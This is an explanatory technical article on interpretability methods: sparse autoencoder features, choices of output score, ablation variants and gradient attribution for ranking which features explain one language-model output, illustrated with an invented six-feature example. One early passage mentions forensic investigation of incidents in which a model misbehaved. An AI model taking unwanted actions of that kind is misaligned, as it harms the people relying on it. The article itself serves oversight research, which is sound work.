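# Evaluating which internal features explain a model's output on a given input

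## What it means for a feature to explain one output

A large language model is a neural network that reads text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The model passes a long list of numbers for each token from layer to layer, and each layer adds to those numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe, in terms a person can follow, how the numbers lead to the output. One of the field's narrower problems is to identify which parts of the model's internal activity produced a particular answer to a particular prompt.

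The problem has recently become more practical. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic has shifted from seeking a full account of a model's mechanisms towards nearer-term safety work, including forensic investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaved. Such an investigation starts from one transcript and one unwanted action. Knowing what an internal component usually does helps, but it doesn't establish what the component did in that case.

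### Splitting the model's activity into features

The list of numbers at one token and one layer is a vector, x, usually with several thousand entries. The network's individual neurons make poor units for reading it, or so most of the field has believed. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their suggested cause is superposition: a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if it gives each concept its own combination of neurons, provided that few concepts are present at once. They therefore rewrite the vector as a sum:

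x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + b + ε

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and zᵢ is its activation, which measures how strongly the feature is present at this token. The vector b is a constant, and ε is the error, the part of x that the other terms don't capture. The full set of features is called the dictionary. Because n is normally much larger than the number of entries in x, there are infinitely many ways to write the same x as such a sum. Requiring nearly all the zᵢ to be zero narrows the choice.

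A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns the dictionary. Its encoder computes each activation as zᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + cᵢ), where wᵢ and cᵢ are learned, and its decoder adds up the active features to give a reconstruction x̂, which is everything in the sum except ε. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, training minimises the average of

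‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, and the right-hand term penalises activation, with λ setting the strength of that penalty. Neither term includes the model's output. A feature is in the dictionary because it helps reconstruct x, whether or not later layers use it.

Even a sparse decomposition leaves many features active. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) uses a smaller SAE, trained on the open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with 32,768 features and 128 active per token. At that rate, a 20-token prompt has about 2,560 non-zero activations in one layer, and a 351-token blog outline, one of the paper's sample texts, would have about 45,000. Many of these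 are the same feature recurring at different tokens, so the number of distinct features is smaller, but an SAE at every layer would multiply the total.

An explanation in terms of features covers only the part of x that the dictionary reconstructs, and some of the explanation for the output may lie in the error term ε. For Templeton and colleagues, the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the model's vectors, leaving up to 35% in ε. The per-token SAE of Der and colleagues did better on a slightly different measure, with the squared length of the error averaging 16% of the squared length of x. Such figures are a poor guide to how much the model's predictions suffer when the reconstruction replaces x. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually made a model's predictions only as good as those of a model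 trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate is a rough extrapolation about older SAEs and is not reliable for current ones, but a low average error doesn't rule out a serious loss. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that an SAE can reconstruct a single dominant component of x accurately and so hide substantial error in everything else.

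Researchers increasingly disagree about whether SAE features are the right units. Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the neurons of a model's MLP layers (the layers that process each token separately) are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) goes further and argues that researchers can study the network directly, without training a second model to approximate it. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is its technical companion. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to the output,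 and found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

Even if neurons turn out to be the right features to use, someone would still have to work out which of them mattered for a given answer. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token for their predictions to stay almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The biggest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

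### The output score

A language model's output is a probability distribution, and a feature can affect it in many ways at once. Measuring how much a feature contributed therefore requires first choosing one number for it to contribute to, called the output score.

For every token v in its vocabulary the model computes a logit, ℓ(v), and the logits fix the probabilities. The log-probability of an answer y is

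log p(y) = ℓ(y) − log Σᵥ exp ℓ(v)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A feature can raise this score by lifting the answer or by pushing down any of its competitors. The question it sets is "why this answer?" The other common choice is a logit difference, ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′), for an answer y and a chosen alternative y′. The sum over the vocabulary cancels, and what remains is the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. Now the question is "why this answer and not that one?"

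Suppose a feature raises the logits of "Sacramento" and "Albany" by 2 each and leaves all other logits unchanged. It increases the log-probability of "Sacramento" but contributes nothing to the difference between the two cities' logits, and both results are correct.

Templeton and colleagues studied the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Their output score was the logit of "Sacramento" minus that of "Albany", the model's likeliest wrong capital, and they measured how far it fell when they switched each feature off. The five features with the largest effects concerned Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which resemble the steps of the inference. They concede that the example is somewhat cherry-picked. With other baseline tokens, the leading features could be broad ones about trivia questions or geographical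 locations, which they suspect lead the model to name a city rather than continue the sentence some other way. If so, those features answer a different question from why the model prefers Sacramento to Albany. When they changed the prompt to ask for the biggest rival of Bryant's team (completion "Boston"), the Bryant and Lakers features still ranked at the top, while the California and Los Angeles features dropped to low effects.

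Some researchers measure a feature's importance without choosing a particular answer to explain. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) uses KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, over the model's entire output. This is a sensible way to find out whether features matter to the output in general, but it is poorly suited to explaining one answer, because removing a feature that favoured "Sacramento" and removing one that opposed it can both produce a large divergence.

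### What a feature responds to, what it could do, and what it did

People use the phrase "what this feature does" to mean the kind of text that activates the feature, how the output would change if someone raised or lowered its activation, or its actual part in producing one output on one input. They often treat evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

Researchers find out what a feature responds to by checking which texts activate it. Templeton and colleagues describe a feature that activates on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also activates on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. They conclude that the feature represents errors in code, but note that these examples show only that it activates in response to bugs.

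To learn what the feature could do, researchers forced its activation to three times its maximum on code that contained no bug, and the model wrote an error message. This is good evidence that the feature can cause an error message, but it is no evidence about what the feature does in an ordinary run, where nobody forces it to an extreme value. The reverse experiment comes closer. On code with a bug, they set the feature to minus five times its maximum, and the model predicted the output that correct code would have given. But that setting goes well beyond removing the feature.

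Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features separately on the text that activates them and the text they promote. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction most favours when projected straight onto the vocabulary. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that appear on this list. Their output score, which is a property of a feature, unlike the S to be explained here, measures how much a listed token gains in rank and probability when the feature is amplified while the model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience,". One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model had an input score of 0.82, because of the word "primary", and an output score of 0.000005. When strongly amplified, it made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 tied to "hair" scored 0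 on input and 0.81 on output. Across 100 randomly chosen features per layer in two Gemma 2 models, features rarely scored high on both.

Lists of tokens can also miss what a feature does. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that a feature may work by changing which earlier positions the model attends to, and such a feature need not correspond to any recognisable input or output token.

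A feature's effect on a particular input is harder to determine, because the same feature can have different effects in different contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee et al., 2026) removed individual features in many contexts in Gemma-2-2B and recorded how the logits changed each time. It compared the reconstruction x̂ with and without the feature, so that the error ε would not be mistaken for an effect of the removal. Few features changed the logits in a consistent direction. The effects varied especially widely for features involved in copying a word from earlier in the prompt, as expected if these features help to promote whichever word is being copied. The average effect of such a feature over many prompts would poorly describe its effect on nearly all of them.

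How strongly a feature activates also doesn't establish whether it explains the output. On the Kobe Bryant prompt, the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active and the California feature the 97th. Recording more activations and outputs may not help. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) proves that these records don't determine the size or sign of the effect of removing a feature if the removal moves the model's state in a direction along which natural prompts never vary.

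### Ranking the features, and a small example

The task is to choose one input and one output score, then rank the active features by how much they contributed to that score. People need a ranking because they can read the descriptions of twenty features but not 45,000. Some methods rank features by activation, some remove each feature and measure how much the score changes (ablation), and some estimate that change from gradients.

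Any of these methods will return a list of the top twenty features, and the list will often look sensible, but that is weak evidence that those features explain the output. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after a 2009 study in which standard brain-scan statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead fish. They warn that SAEs, and even causal analyses, can yield plausible-looking explanations of randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing, so a ranking needs checking against something other than the reader's sense of what fits.

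Ranking features by how well they explain an output is similar to ranking documents in a search engine. The input and its output together correspond to the query, the features to the documents, and the score to the ranking function. Search engine evaluators have long tested ranking functions on a fixed collection of queries for which people have already judged which documents are relevant. Interpretability researchers use parts of this method, but applying all of it to features remains a proposal. The analogy is weak when it comes to judging relevance, because a reader can usually tell whether a document is relevant by reading it, whereas a feature about basketball may be active throughout a prompt about basketball and have no influence on the answer.

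An invented example makes the methods easier to compare. Six features, A to F, are active on one input, and the output score depends on them by a formula that no real model supplies:

S = 2A + 0.1B + 4 tanh(C) + 1.5 max(D, E) − F

| Feature | Activation | Its term in S | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.00 | contributes in proportion to its activation |
| B | 6 | 0.60 | strong but almost idle |
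| C | 3 | 3.98 | saturated |
| D | 2 | 3.00, shared with E | half of a redundant pair |
| E | 1.9 | 3.00, shared with D | half of a redundant pair |
| F | 1.5 | −1.50 | suppressor |

The terms add up to about 8.08. If S is a logit difference, F favours the rival answer, and swapping the two answers would make F's contribution positive. Because tanh levels off just below 1, C's contribution is already nearly at its maximum, and doubling C's activation would add only 0.02 to S. Doubling E would add 2.7, although at E's current activation of 1.9, the larger D sets the value of their shared term. B has by far the highest activation of the six, and doubling it would add 0.6.

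## Ablation: removing a feature and measuring the change

The most direct way to find out what a feature contributed to an output is to run the model again without it. Researchers call this ablation, and the resulting drop in the output score is the feature's ablation effect. They often use this effect to check other rankings of features, but it depends on how they define removing a feature.

### One ablation, step by step

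Take a feature dᵢ from a dictionary for one layer of the model. To measure its effect on one prompt, a researcher

1. runs the model on the prompt, records the layer's vector x at every token, and reads the output score S;
2. uses the SAE's encoder to find the tokens at which the feature is active, and its activation zᵢ at each of them;
3. replaces x with x − zᵢdᵢ at those tokens;
4. lets the remaining layers finish the forward pass (a single run from input to output) from the altered vectors;
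5. reads the output score again and subtracts it from the original.

In symbols,

ablation effect of feature i = S(x) − S(x − zᵢdᵢ)

Step 3 leaves the other features, the constant b and the error ε in that layer unchanged. The change can still spread, because later layers work from the altered vectors, and attention (the mechanism that moves information between tokens) can carry it to other tokens. A positive effect means the feature supported the output, and a negative effect means it opposed the output. The sign convention varies between papers. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) subtracts in the opposite order, so a feature that supports the output gets a negative number.

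Ablation detects effects in cases where we expect them. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied features that respond to a single word, for which the expected effect of removal is fairly clear. They subtracted each feature as in step 3 and recorded the logit of its word. In 178 of 208 layer tests, the logit fell significantly more than it did after subtracting random features with similar activation. On Gemma-2-2B, the fall was 13 to 30 times larger in the last quarter of the layers than in the first, so a ranking that mixes features from different layers may partly reflect depth.

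In the invented example, S starts at 8.08. Setting each activation to zero in turn gives these effects:

| Feature | Activation | S after removal | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6.08 | 2.00 |
| B | 6 | 7.48 | 0.60 |
| C | 3 | 4.10 | 3.98 |
| D | 2 | 7.93 | 0.15 |
| E | 1.9 | 8.08 | 0.00 |
| F | 1.5 | 9.58 | −1.50 |

Ranked by signed effect, the features are in the order C, A, B, D, E, F. B is only third even though it has by far the highest activation. D's score is close to zero because E replaces it when it is removed. Ranking by absolute size, as Marks and colleagues do when they select features, moves F from last place to third. This ranking is better for a reader who wants to know everything that shaped the answer, including features that worked against it.

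### What to put in the feature's place

Removing a feature means setting its activation to another value r, so the general form of step 3 is x − (zᵢ − r)dᵢ. The simplest choice is r = 0. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of ablation in an image model, notes that the results depend on this choice and that researchers often do not state it.

Setting an attention head (one of the separate units that make up an attention layer) or a neuron to zero is hard to justify. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary because there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for a model component. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that SAE features are different, because training pushes each of them to be zero on most inputs. This is a good argument for zero ablation of SAE features, but it would not apply if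 researchers used neurons as their features instead.

A basketball feature is zero on most text, but setting it to zero on text about basketball creates a combination that may never have occurred in training, with every other sign of basketball present and this one missing. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which replacing a component's value can do damage. It can delete information about the input, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure, and it can insert false or contradictory information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. In their example, a classifier relies on one component to tell two inputs apart. If the component's information is deleted, the classifier should give each label half the probability. If the value from the other input is inserted, the classifier gives the wrong label all the probability, and the component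 looks far more important than it is.

Mean ablation and resample ablation both take the replacement value r from other prompts. Mean ablation sets the feature to its average activation over a reference set. Resample ablation sets it to its activation on a prompt drawn from that set, and repeats this for many draws. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) stresses that the two are quite different, because resample ablation averages the effects of many replacements, whereas mean ablation measures the effect of one average replacement.

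The example shows how much this can matter. Suppose A averages 0.1 over the reference prompts, and C is 0 on half of them and 4 on the other half, so it averages 2.

| Replacement | Effect of A | Effect of C |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.00 | 3.98 |
| Mean | 1.80 | 0.12 |
| Resample, averaged over draws | 1.80 | 1.98 |

Under mean ablation, C's measured effect falls from 3.98 to 0.12, below A's, because C's mean activation of 2 is already enough to saturate the tanh, even though C never has that activation on any reference prompt. With resampling, C ranks first again. For features that are usually off and occasionally strong, as SAE features are, the mean can be a less natural value than zero.

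Li and Janson propose choosing r by optimisation instead. Their optimal ablation replaces a component's value with the constant a* that does the least damage on average over a set of inputs X:

a* = the a that minimises the average of L(M(X, a), M(X))

Here M(X) is the model's normal output, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the distance between them. A constant carries no information about the particular input, so fixing the component at any constant completely deletes the information it carried. If some constants do more damage than a*, the excess must come from spoofing. In the example, with squared error in S as the distance, the best constant for C is about 0.55, far from its mean of 2, and the measured effect on this input is again 1.98.

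Li and Janson tested optimal ablation on GPT-2 small with indirect object identification, one of the most widely used tasks in interpretability research. In a typical prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the model predicts "John". For 156 components (attention heads and MLP layers), they compared each method's results with those of counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement value from the same prompt with different names. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean, 0.828 for resample and 0.907 for optimal. For the median component, the optimal-ablation effect was 11% of the zero-ablation effect, so by their account most of what zero ablation measured was spoofing. The gap may be smaller for SAE features, for which zero is a more natural value.

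Optimal ablation is hard to apply to a single input. If the replacement constant is chosen using only that prompt, the constant that does the least damage is the feature's original activation, so every feature's measured effect is zero. The researcher has to choose a wider set of prompts, and the ranking of features depends on that set.

The choice of ablation method can change the finding. In an informal experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a researcher ablated attention heads in layer 12 to find which one drives an SAE feature for repeated words. Under zero ablation, head 3 seemed clearly responsible, since removing it cut the feature's activation by 57%, compared with 12% for head 6. Under mean ablation, removing head 3 raised the activation by 7%, and the largest change was a 14% rise from removing head 2. The experiment covered only one feature in one layer.

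### Patching from a contrasting prompt

In activation patching, a researcher takes r from a single prompt chosen to differ in one respect, rather than from an average over many prompts. Marks and colleagues pair "The teacher" with "The teachers", and their output score is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". They then set each feature in the run on "The teacher" to the activation it had on "The teachers".

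A feature with the same activation on both prompts has an effect of exactly zero, however much the model relies on it. This helps explain why the model chose a singular verb, for example, because features that only signal that a verb should come next drop out of the ranking. Features that are inactive on the original prompt can also enter the ranking, since patching may activate them. The ranking therefore explains only the difference between the two outputs.

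Results also depend on which word is changed and how. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied attention heads on the indirect object task. When they changed the second mention of the repeated name, they missed most of the three heads known to copy the answer into the output. When they changed the other two name positions, almost every version of the method found all three. They also compared swapping in a similar word with adding random noise to the model's representation of the original word. In tests of factual recall, the peak in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. They recommend swapping because, they argue, noise puts the model in a state that did not occur in training.

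Patching can be done in either direction. Noising puts activations from the contrasting run into the original run, while denoising restores original activations to the contrasting run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that noising shows whether a component was necessary for the behaviour, and denoising shows whether it was sufficient to bring the behaviour back. In the example, removing D from the full set has an effect of 0.15, but restoring it alone to a run with all six features off has an effect of 3.00, which would rank it above A.

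A good contrasting prompt isn't always available. Changing a name or a number in a short sentence is easy, but a long transcript in which a model misbehaved has no obvious counterpart. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, recommends zero ablation when there is no contrasting pair, but warns that this method can push activations outside their normal range. Marks and colleagues also set features to zero when they have only one input.

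### How to measure the change

The choice between a log-probability and a logit difference determines what the ranking measures, as the Sacramento example showed, and affects how large the effects appear relative to one another.

Suppose the model in the invented example has only two possible answers and S is the difference between their logits. The favoured answer has a probability of 0.9997. Removing A lowers this by 0.002 and removing C lowers it by 0.016, so C's effect is eight times A's in probability but only twice A's in logit difference. *How to use and interpret activation patching* warns of this distortion and prefers scores that are roughly linear in the logits, among which it counts log-probability. Log-probability is close enough to linear when the answer is fairly unlikely. When the answer already has nearly all the probability, as here, log-probability understates A's effect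 relative to C's, just as probability does, and only the logit difference keeps the two in proportion.

Features that oppose the answer can also be missed when the score is probability. Zhang and Nanda give the example of a head in GPT-2 small that is known to work against the right name. They restored heads to a run in which the right name had an average probability of just 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. This head scored −0.022, which missed the −0.027 cut-off for detecting a harmful head, but they detected it when they used logit difference as the score. They also see it as an advantage that logit difference is unaffected by a head that boosts every name equally.

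KL divergence doesn't distinguish features that support the answer from features that oppose it, so it is useful mainly for choosing which features to examine further.

### Keeping or dropping the error term

Subtracting zᵢdᵢ from x keeps the error term. Some researchers instead run the model on the reconstruction x̂ and measure S(x̂) − S(x̂ − zᵢdᵢ). Hoang and colleagues made a comparison of this kind. It is internally consistent, but it describes a model that computes from x̂, and that model may give a different answer from the original. Researchers should avoid measuring S(x) − S(x̂ − zᵢdᵢ), because that difference includes the effect of dropping the error term as well as the effect of removing the feature.

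The ranking can change even when the comparison is consistent. Suppose the error term added 3 to the input of the tanh in the example. With the error included, removing C would lower S by only 0.02, because the error alone would keep the tanh saturated. On the reconstruction, the same removal would lower S by 3.98.

Marks and colleagues rank the error terms alongside the features. In their SAEs for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, the errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance. Removing the errors in the main vectors passed between layers severely disrupted the model, while removing those in the outputs of the attention and MLP layers did less harm. Ranking the errors seems the best policy for explaining a single output. It requires one extra ablation per error term, and if an error ranks near the top, the reader knows that the named features leave out something important.

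### One token or all of them

A feature is often active at several tokens of a prompt. A researcher can remove it from all of them to measure its total effect, or from one token at a time to see where it mattered. Marks and colleagues keep tokens separate when their prompts follow a fixed template and add up the effects over tokens when they don't. The sum may differ from the effect of removing the feature everywhere. If D and E were one feature at two tokens, the separate effects would add up to 0.15, but the effect of removing both would be 3.00.

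An ablation applied at every token position should usually skip the marker that many models place at the start of every text. The marker's vector is the same for every prompt, so Li and Janson leave it unchanged.

To learn how important a feature is in general, researchers commonly measure it at the token in a corpus where it is most active. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, shows that this convention can distort comparisons between SAE dictionaries. Another SAE for the same layer assigns slightly different activations, so the peak may fall on a different token. The researcher is then comparing two places in the text as well as two dictionaries.

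Noël trained six SAEs on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B from the same random starting point, so that each feature number referred to the same feature in all six. One was the baseline, and each of the others differed from it in one training choice, such as the learning rate or the order of the training text. Noël did the same for Gemma-3-1B. For each measurement, Noël set one feature to zero at one token and recorded the KL divergence between the next-token distributions before and after.

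On average, pairs of the six dictionaries had their peak at the same token for 13.9% of features on Gemma-2-2B and 11.3% on Gemma-3-1B. On Gemma-2-2B, choosing at random among the tokens where the feature was active would have given 3.5% agreement. Agreement fell from 18.1% on 96 sequences to 10.0% on 1,536, because each feature's peak could fall on more tokens in the larger sample.

Noël then calculated how much of the variation in measured effects came from the interaction between feature and dictionary. This interaction is large when a feature looks important in one dictionary and unimportant in another, which would reorder a ranking. When Noël measured each dictionary at its own peak tokens, the interaction made up 7.6% of the variance on Gemma-2-2B and 11.9% on Gemma-3-1B. When Noël measured the same features at tokens common to all six dictionaries, it fell to 0.0% (too small to detect)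 and 2.4%. Most of the apparent disagreement between dictionaries had therefore come from the choice of token.

The result is convincing for Gemma-2-2B and weaker for Gemma-3-1B, where a different rule for picking the common tokens left 6.3%. Suitable common tokens existed for only 55% and 35% of the features, both models belong to one family, and the SAEs had little training by current standards. The starting problem also appears in Google's public dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. Noël matched similar features across pairs of these dictionaries, and even in the best pair only 48% of the matched features had the same peak token. An accompanying audit of five papers concludes that none reports the position of its measurements. That seems harsh on Cho and colleagues, who state that they average over all active tokens, and on Marks and colleagues, who explain how they combine them.

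Explaining a single output avoids part of this problem. The prompt is fixed, the output score is measured at the answer, and removing the feature at every token where it is active means the researcher doesn't have to choose a peak. Corresponding features in two dictionaries may still activate at different tokens of the prompt, and the researcher still has to report where the feature was removed. Noël also found, in an early run on Gemma-2-2B, that 67.4% of the variance came from differences between tokens for the same feature in the same dictionary. This is a strong reason to measure a feature's importance on the prompt itself, since its importance elsewhere in a corpus is poor evidence of its importance there.

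Noël also recommends dividing each effect by the size of the change to x, because removing a strong feature is a bigger intervention than removing a weak one. In a comparison of rarely active trained features with features from an untrained dictionary, the trained features did worse on raw effects but better per unit of change. Dividing would also reorder the features in the example. If each direction has length 1, A scores 2.0 per unit and C scores 1.33. The correction makes sense for comparing dictionaries, but the raw effect is the better measure for explaining one output, because a feature's strength on this input is part of what it contributed.

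### Different ablations, different answers

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines how these choices affect the evaluation of circuits, which are subsets of a model's components thought to carry out a task. Researchers commonly test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring its faithfulness, which is how much of the model's performance remains. The original work on the indirect object circuit found that 87% of the logit difference remained under mean ablation. Miller and colleagues got lower scores with resample ablation, and even lower ones when they ablated at every token instead of only the tokens that the circuit leaves out. Scores rose substantially when they ablated the connections between components instead of the components themselves. Some combinations of choices gave scores above 100%, and others gave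 scores below zero.

Even with the method fixed, scores varied widely between prompts, so a circuit that is faithful on average can be unfaithful on the prompt someone wants to explain.

They also studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation removes this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit, but resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection doesn't count. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic search methods against the zero-ablation answer and found that all three fell short, although the methods relied on resampling or an approximation to it. When the methods were tested against the resampling answer, with two of them adapted to work on connections,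 all three were perfect.

The same thing can happen with rankings of features. If a score that estimates the effect of patching from a contrasting prompt is checked against zero ablations, a poor result may show only that the two procedures measure different effects. A causal reference is usable only if it records the replacement value, the output score, the treatment of the error term and the tokens. When there is no strong reason to prefer one replacement, measuring the leading features under two of them is a precaution that takes little extra work. A feature that ranks high under both is a safer choice than one that ranks high under only one.

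### The cost of measuring every feature

Ablation requires one ordinary forward pass and then another for each feature removed. Measuring every activation in one layer separately would take about 2,560 passes for the 20-token prompt of the previous section and about 45,000 for the 351-token outline. Removing a feature at all its tokens together takes only one pass per distinct feature. The researcher can also skip recomputing the layers before the ablation, since nothing in them has changed.

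More careful methods require more computation. For one layer and one prompt, resampling each of the 2,560 activations 20 times takes 51,200 passes, and optimal ablation requires a separate optimisation for every feature. Researchers can save passes by ablating only a selection of promising features, but they may miss an important one. Marks and colleagues judged exact measurement too inefficient for very large numbers of components and used gradients to estimate the effects of many ablations at once.

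## Gradient attribution: estimating all ablations from one backward pass

Gradients provide estimates of the effects of thousands of ablations at once, without a forward pass for each. The gradient of the output score, ∇S(x), lists how fast S changes as each entry of x changes. Software for training neural networks computes gradients in a backward pass, which starts at the output and works back towards the input. One backward pass gives the gradient at every layer and every token.

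### From ablation to gradient

Replacing a feature's activation zᵢ with r changes x to x − (zᵢ − r)dᵢ. A first-order Taylor expansion treats S as a straight line near x:

S(x − (zᵢ − r)dᵢ) ≈ S(x) − (zᵢ − r) dᵢ·∇S(x)

Subtracting this from S(x) gives an estimate of the ablation effect:

attribution of feature i = (zᵢ − r) gᵢ, where gᵢ = dᵢ·∇S(x)

Here gᵢ is the rate at which S changes with the feature's activation. For zero ablation the attribution is zᵢgᵢ, and for mean ablation and activation patching r takes the values described earlier. Nanda introduced the patched version in *Attribution Patching*. It requires a forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass, while zero ablation requires only one forward pass and one backward pass.

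A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass. Scoring every activation in a layer for the 20-token prompt discussed earlier therefore takes the equivalent of three forward passes instead of about 2,560. Nanda estimates a 30,000-fold reduction in compute for patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

Attributions within one layer can be added, so a feature's attribution over the whole prompt is the sum of its attributions at each token. The same backward pass also gives a score for the SAE's error term, ε·∇S(x). Adding attributions across layers makes no sense, because an early feature may act through a later one and the sum would count the same influence twice.

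The estimate is also linear in r, which has an awkward consequence. Averaging it over many replacement values gives the same result as using the average value once, so attribution can't distinguish resample ablation from mean ablation, although their true effects can differ widely. For features A and C of the invented example, with the reference prompts used earlier, the estimates and true effects are:

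| Replacement | A, estimated | A, true | C, estimated | C, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.12 | 3.98 |
| Mean | 1.80 | 1.80 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Resample, averaged over draws | 1.80 | 1.80 | 0.04 | 1.98 |

### Where the straight line fails

With zero as the replacement, the attributions for all six features are:

| Feature | Activation | Gradient | Attribution | Ablation effect |
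|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| B | 6 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 3 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 3.98 |
| D | 2 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 0.15 |
| E | 1.9 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| F | 1.5 | −1.00 | −1.50 | −1.50 |

Attribution is exact for A, B and F because S is linear in each of them. C and D swap ranks, with C falling from first to fourth.

C is saturated, so its gradient is close to zero. Removing C takes it down the steep part of the tanh curve, which the gradient at 3 doesn't reflect, so the estimate understates C's effect. The estimate overstates D's effect. Lowering D slightly lowers S at a rate of 1.5 per unit, and the estimate extends that rate to D = 0, but S stops falling once D drops below 1.9, where E takes over.

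D's inflated score is easy to catch, since a researcher who ablates the top few features will find that removing D has little effect. C's score is more dangerous, because a feature that looks unimportant may never be tested. Nanda therefore worries more about missed components than about false positives, and presents attribution as a way to find candidates for exact patching.

The estimate works best when the change is small. Nanda found it decent for attention head outputs and bad for the residual stream, the main vector that passes from layer to layer. A single feature is only a small part of that vector, so ablating it is a smaller change than ablating the whole vector. Marks and colleagues found that the estimates for SAE features and error terms were accurate in most of Pythia-70M, but too low in the first layer's MLP and the early layers' residual stream.

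The gradient also depends on the run in which it is taken, so the estimated effect of the same feature can be negligible or very large. When denoising, a researcher takes the gradient in the run to which the feature will be restored. If C is restored to a run with all six features off, the gradient is 4 and the estimate is 12, about three times the true effect of 3.98.

The output score can also add curvature. Suppose again that the model has only two answers and S is the difference between their logits. If the researcher explains the log-probability of the favoured answer instead of S, A's attribution is 0.0006, but removing A lowers the log-probability by 0.0020. Using the logit difference avoids this error. KL divergence is worse because it is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero and every feature gets an attribution of zero.

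### What could move the output and what did

Researchers sometimes rank features by the gradient gᵢ alone, which measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, whether or not the feature is active. If the example had a seventh feature G with a term 5G and an activation of 0, G would have the largest gradient but would have contributed nothing to the output. Multiplying the gradient by the activation estimates how much each feature contributed.

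The gradient alone also depends on the arbitrary scale of dᵢ. Doubling the length of dᵢ and halving zᵢ leaves zᵢdᵢ, and therefore the model, unchanged. This doubles gᵢ but doesn't change the product zᵢgᵢ.

Sensitivity is still the right measure for someone who wants to change the model's behaviour. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, suggest using gradient methods to find SAE features that would have a significant effect if activated.

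### Counting only the direct path

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so part of what a feature contributes at the final token travels unchanged to the end of the model, where the output layer turns it into logits. Direct logit attribution counts only this part. For a logit difference between answers y and y′, it is

zᵢ dᵢ·(u(y) − u(y′)) / σ

where u(y) is the vector that the output layer uses to compute the logit of y. Before that, a final normalisation step divides the residual stream by σ, which the method holds fixed. This is the projection onto the vocabulary that Arad and colleagues used to list a feature's favoured tokens, scaled by the feature's activation on this prompt. It requires no backward pass.

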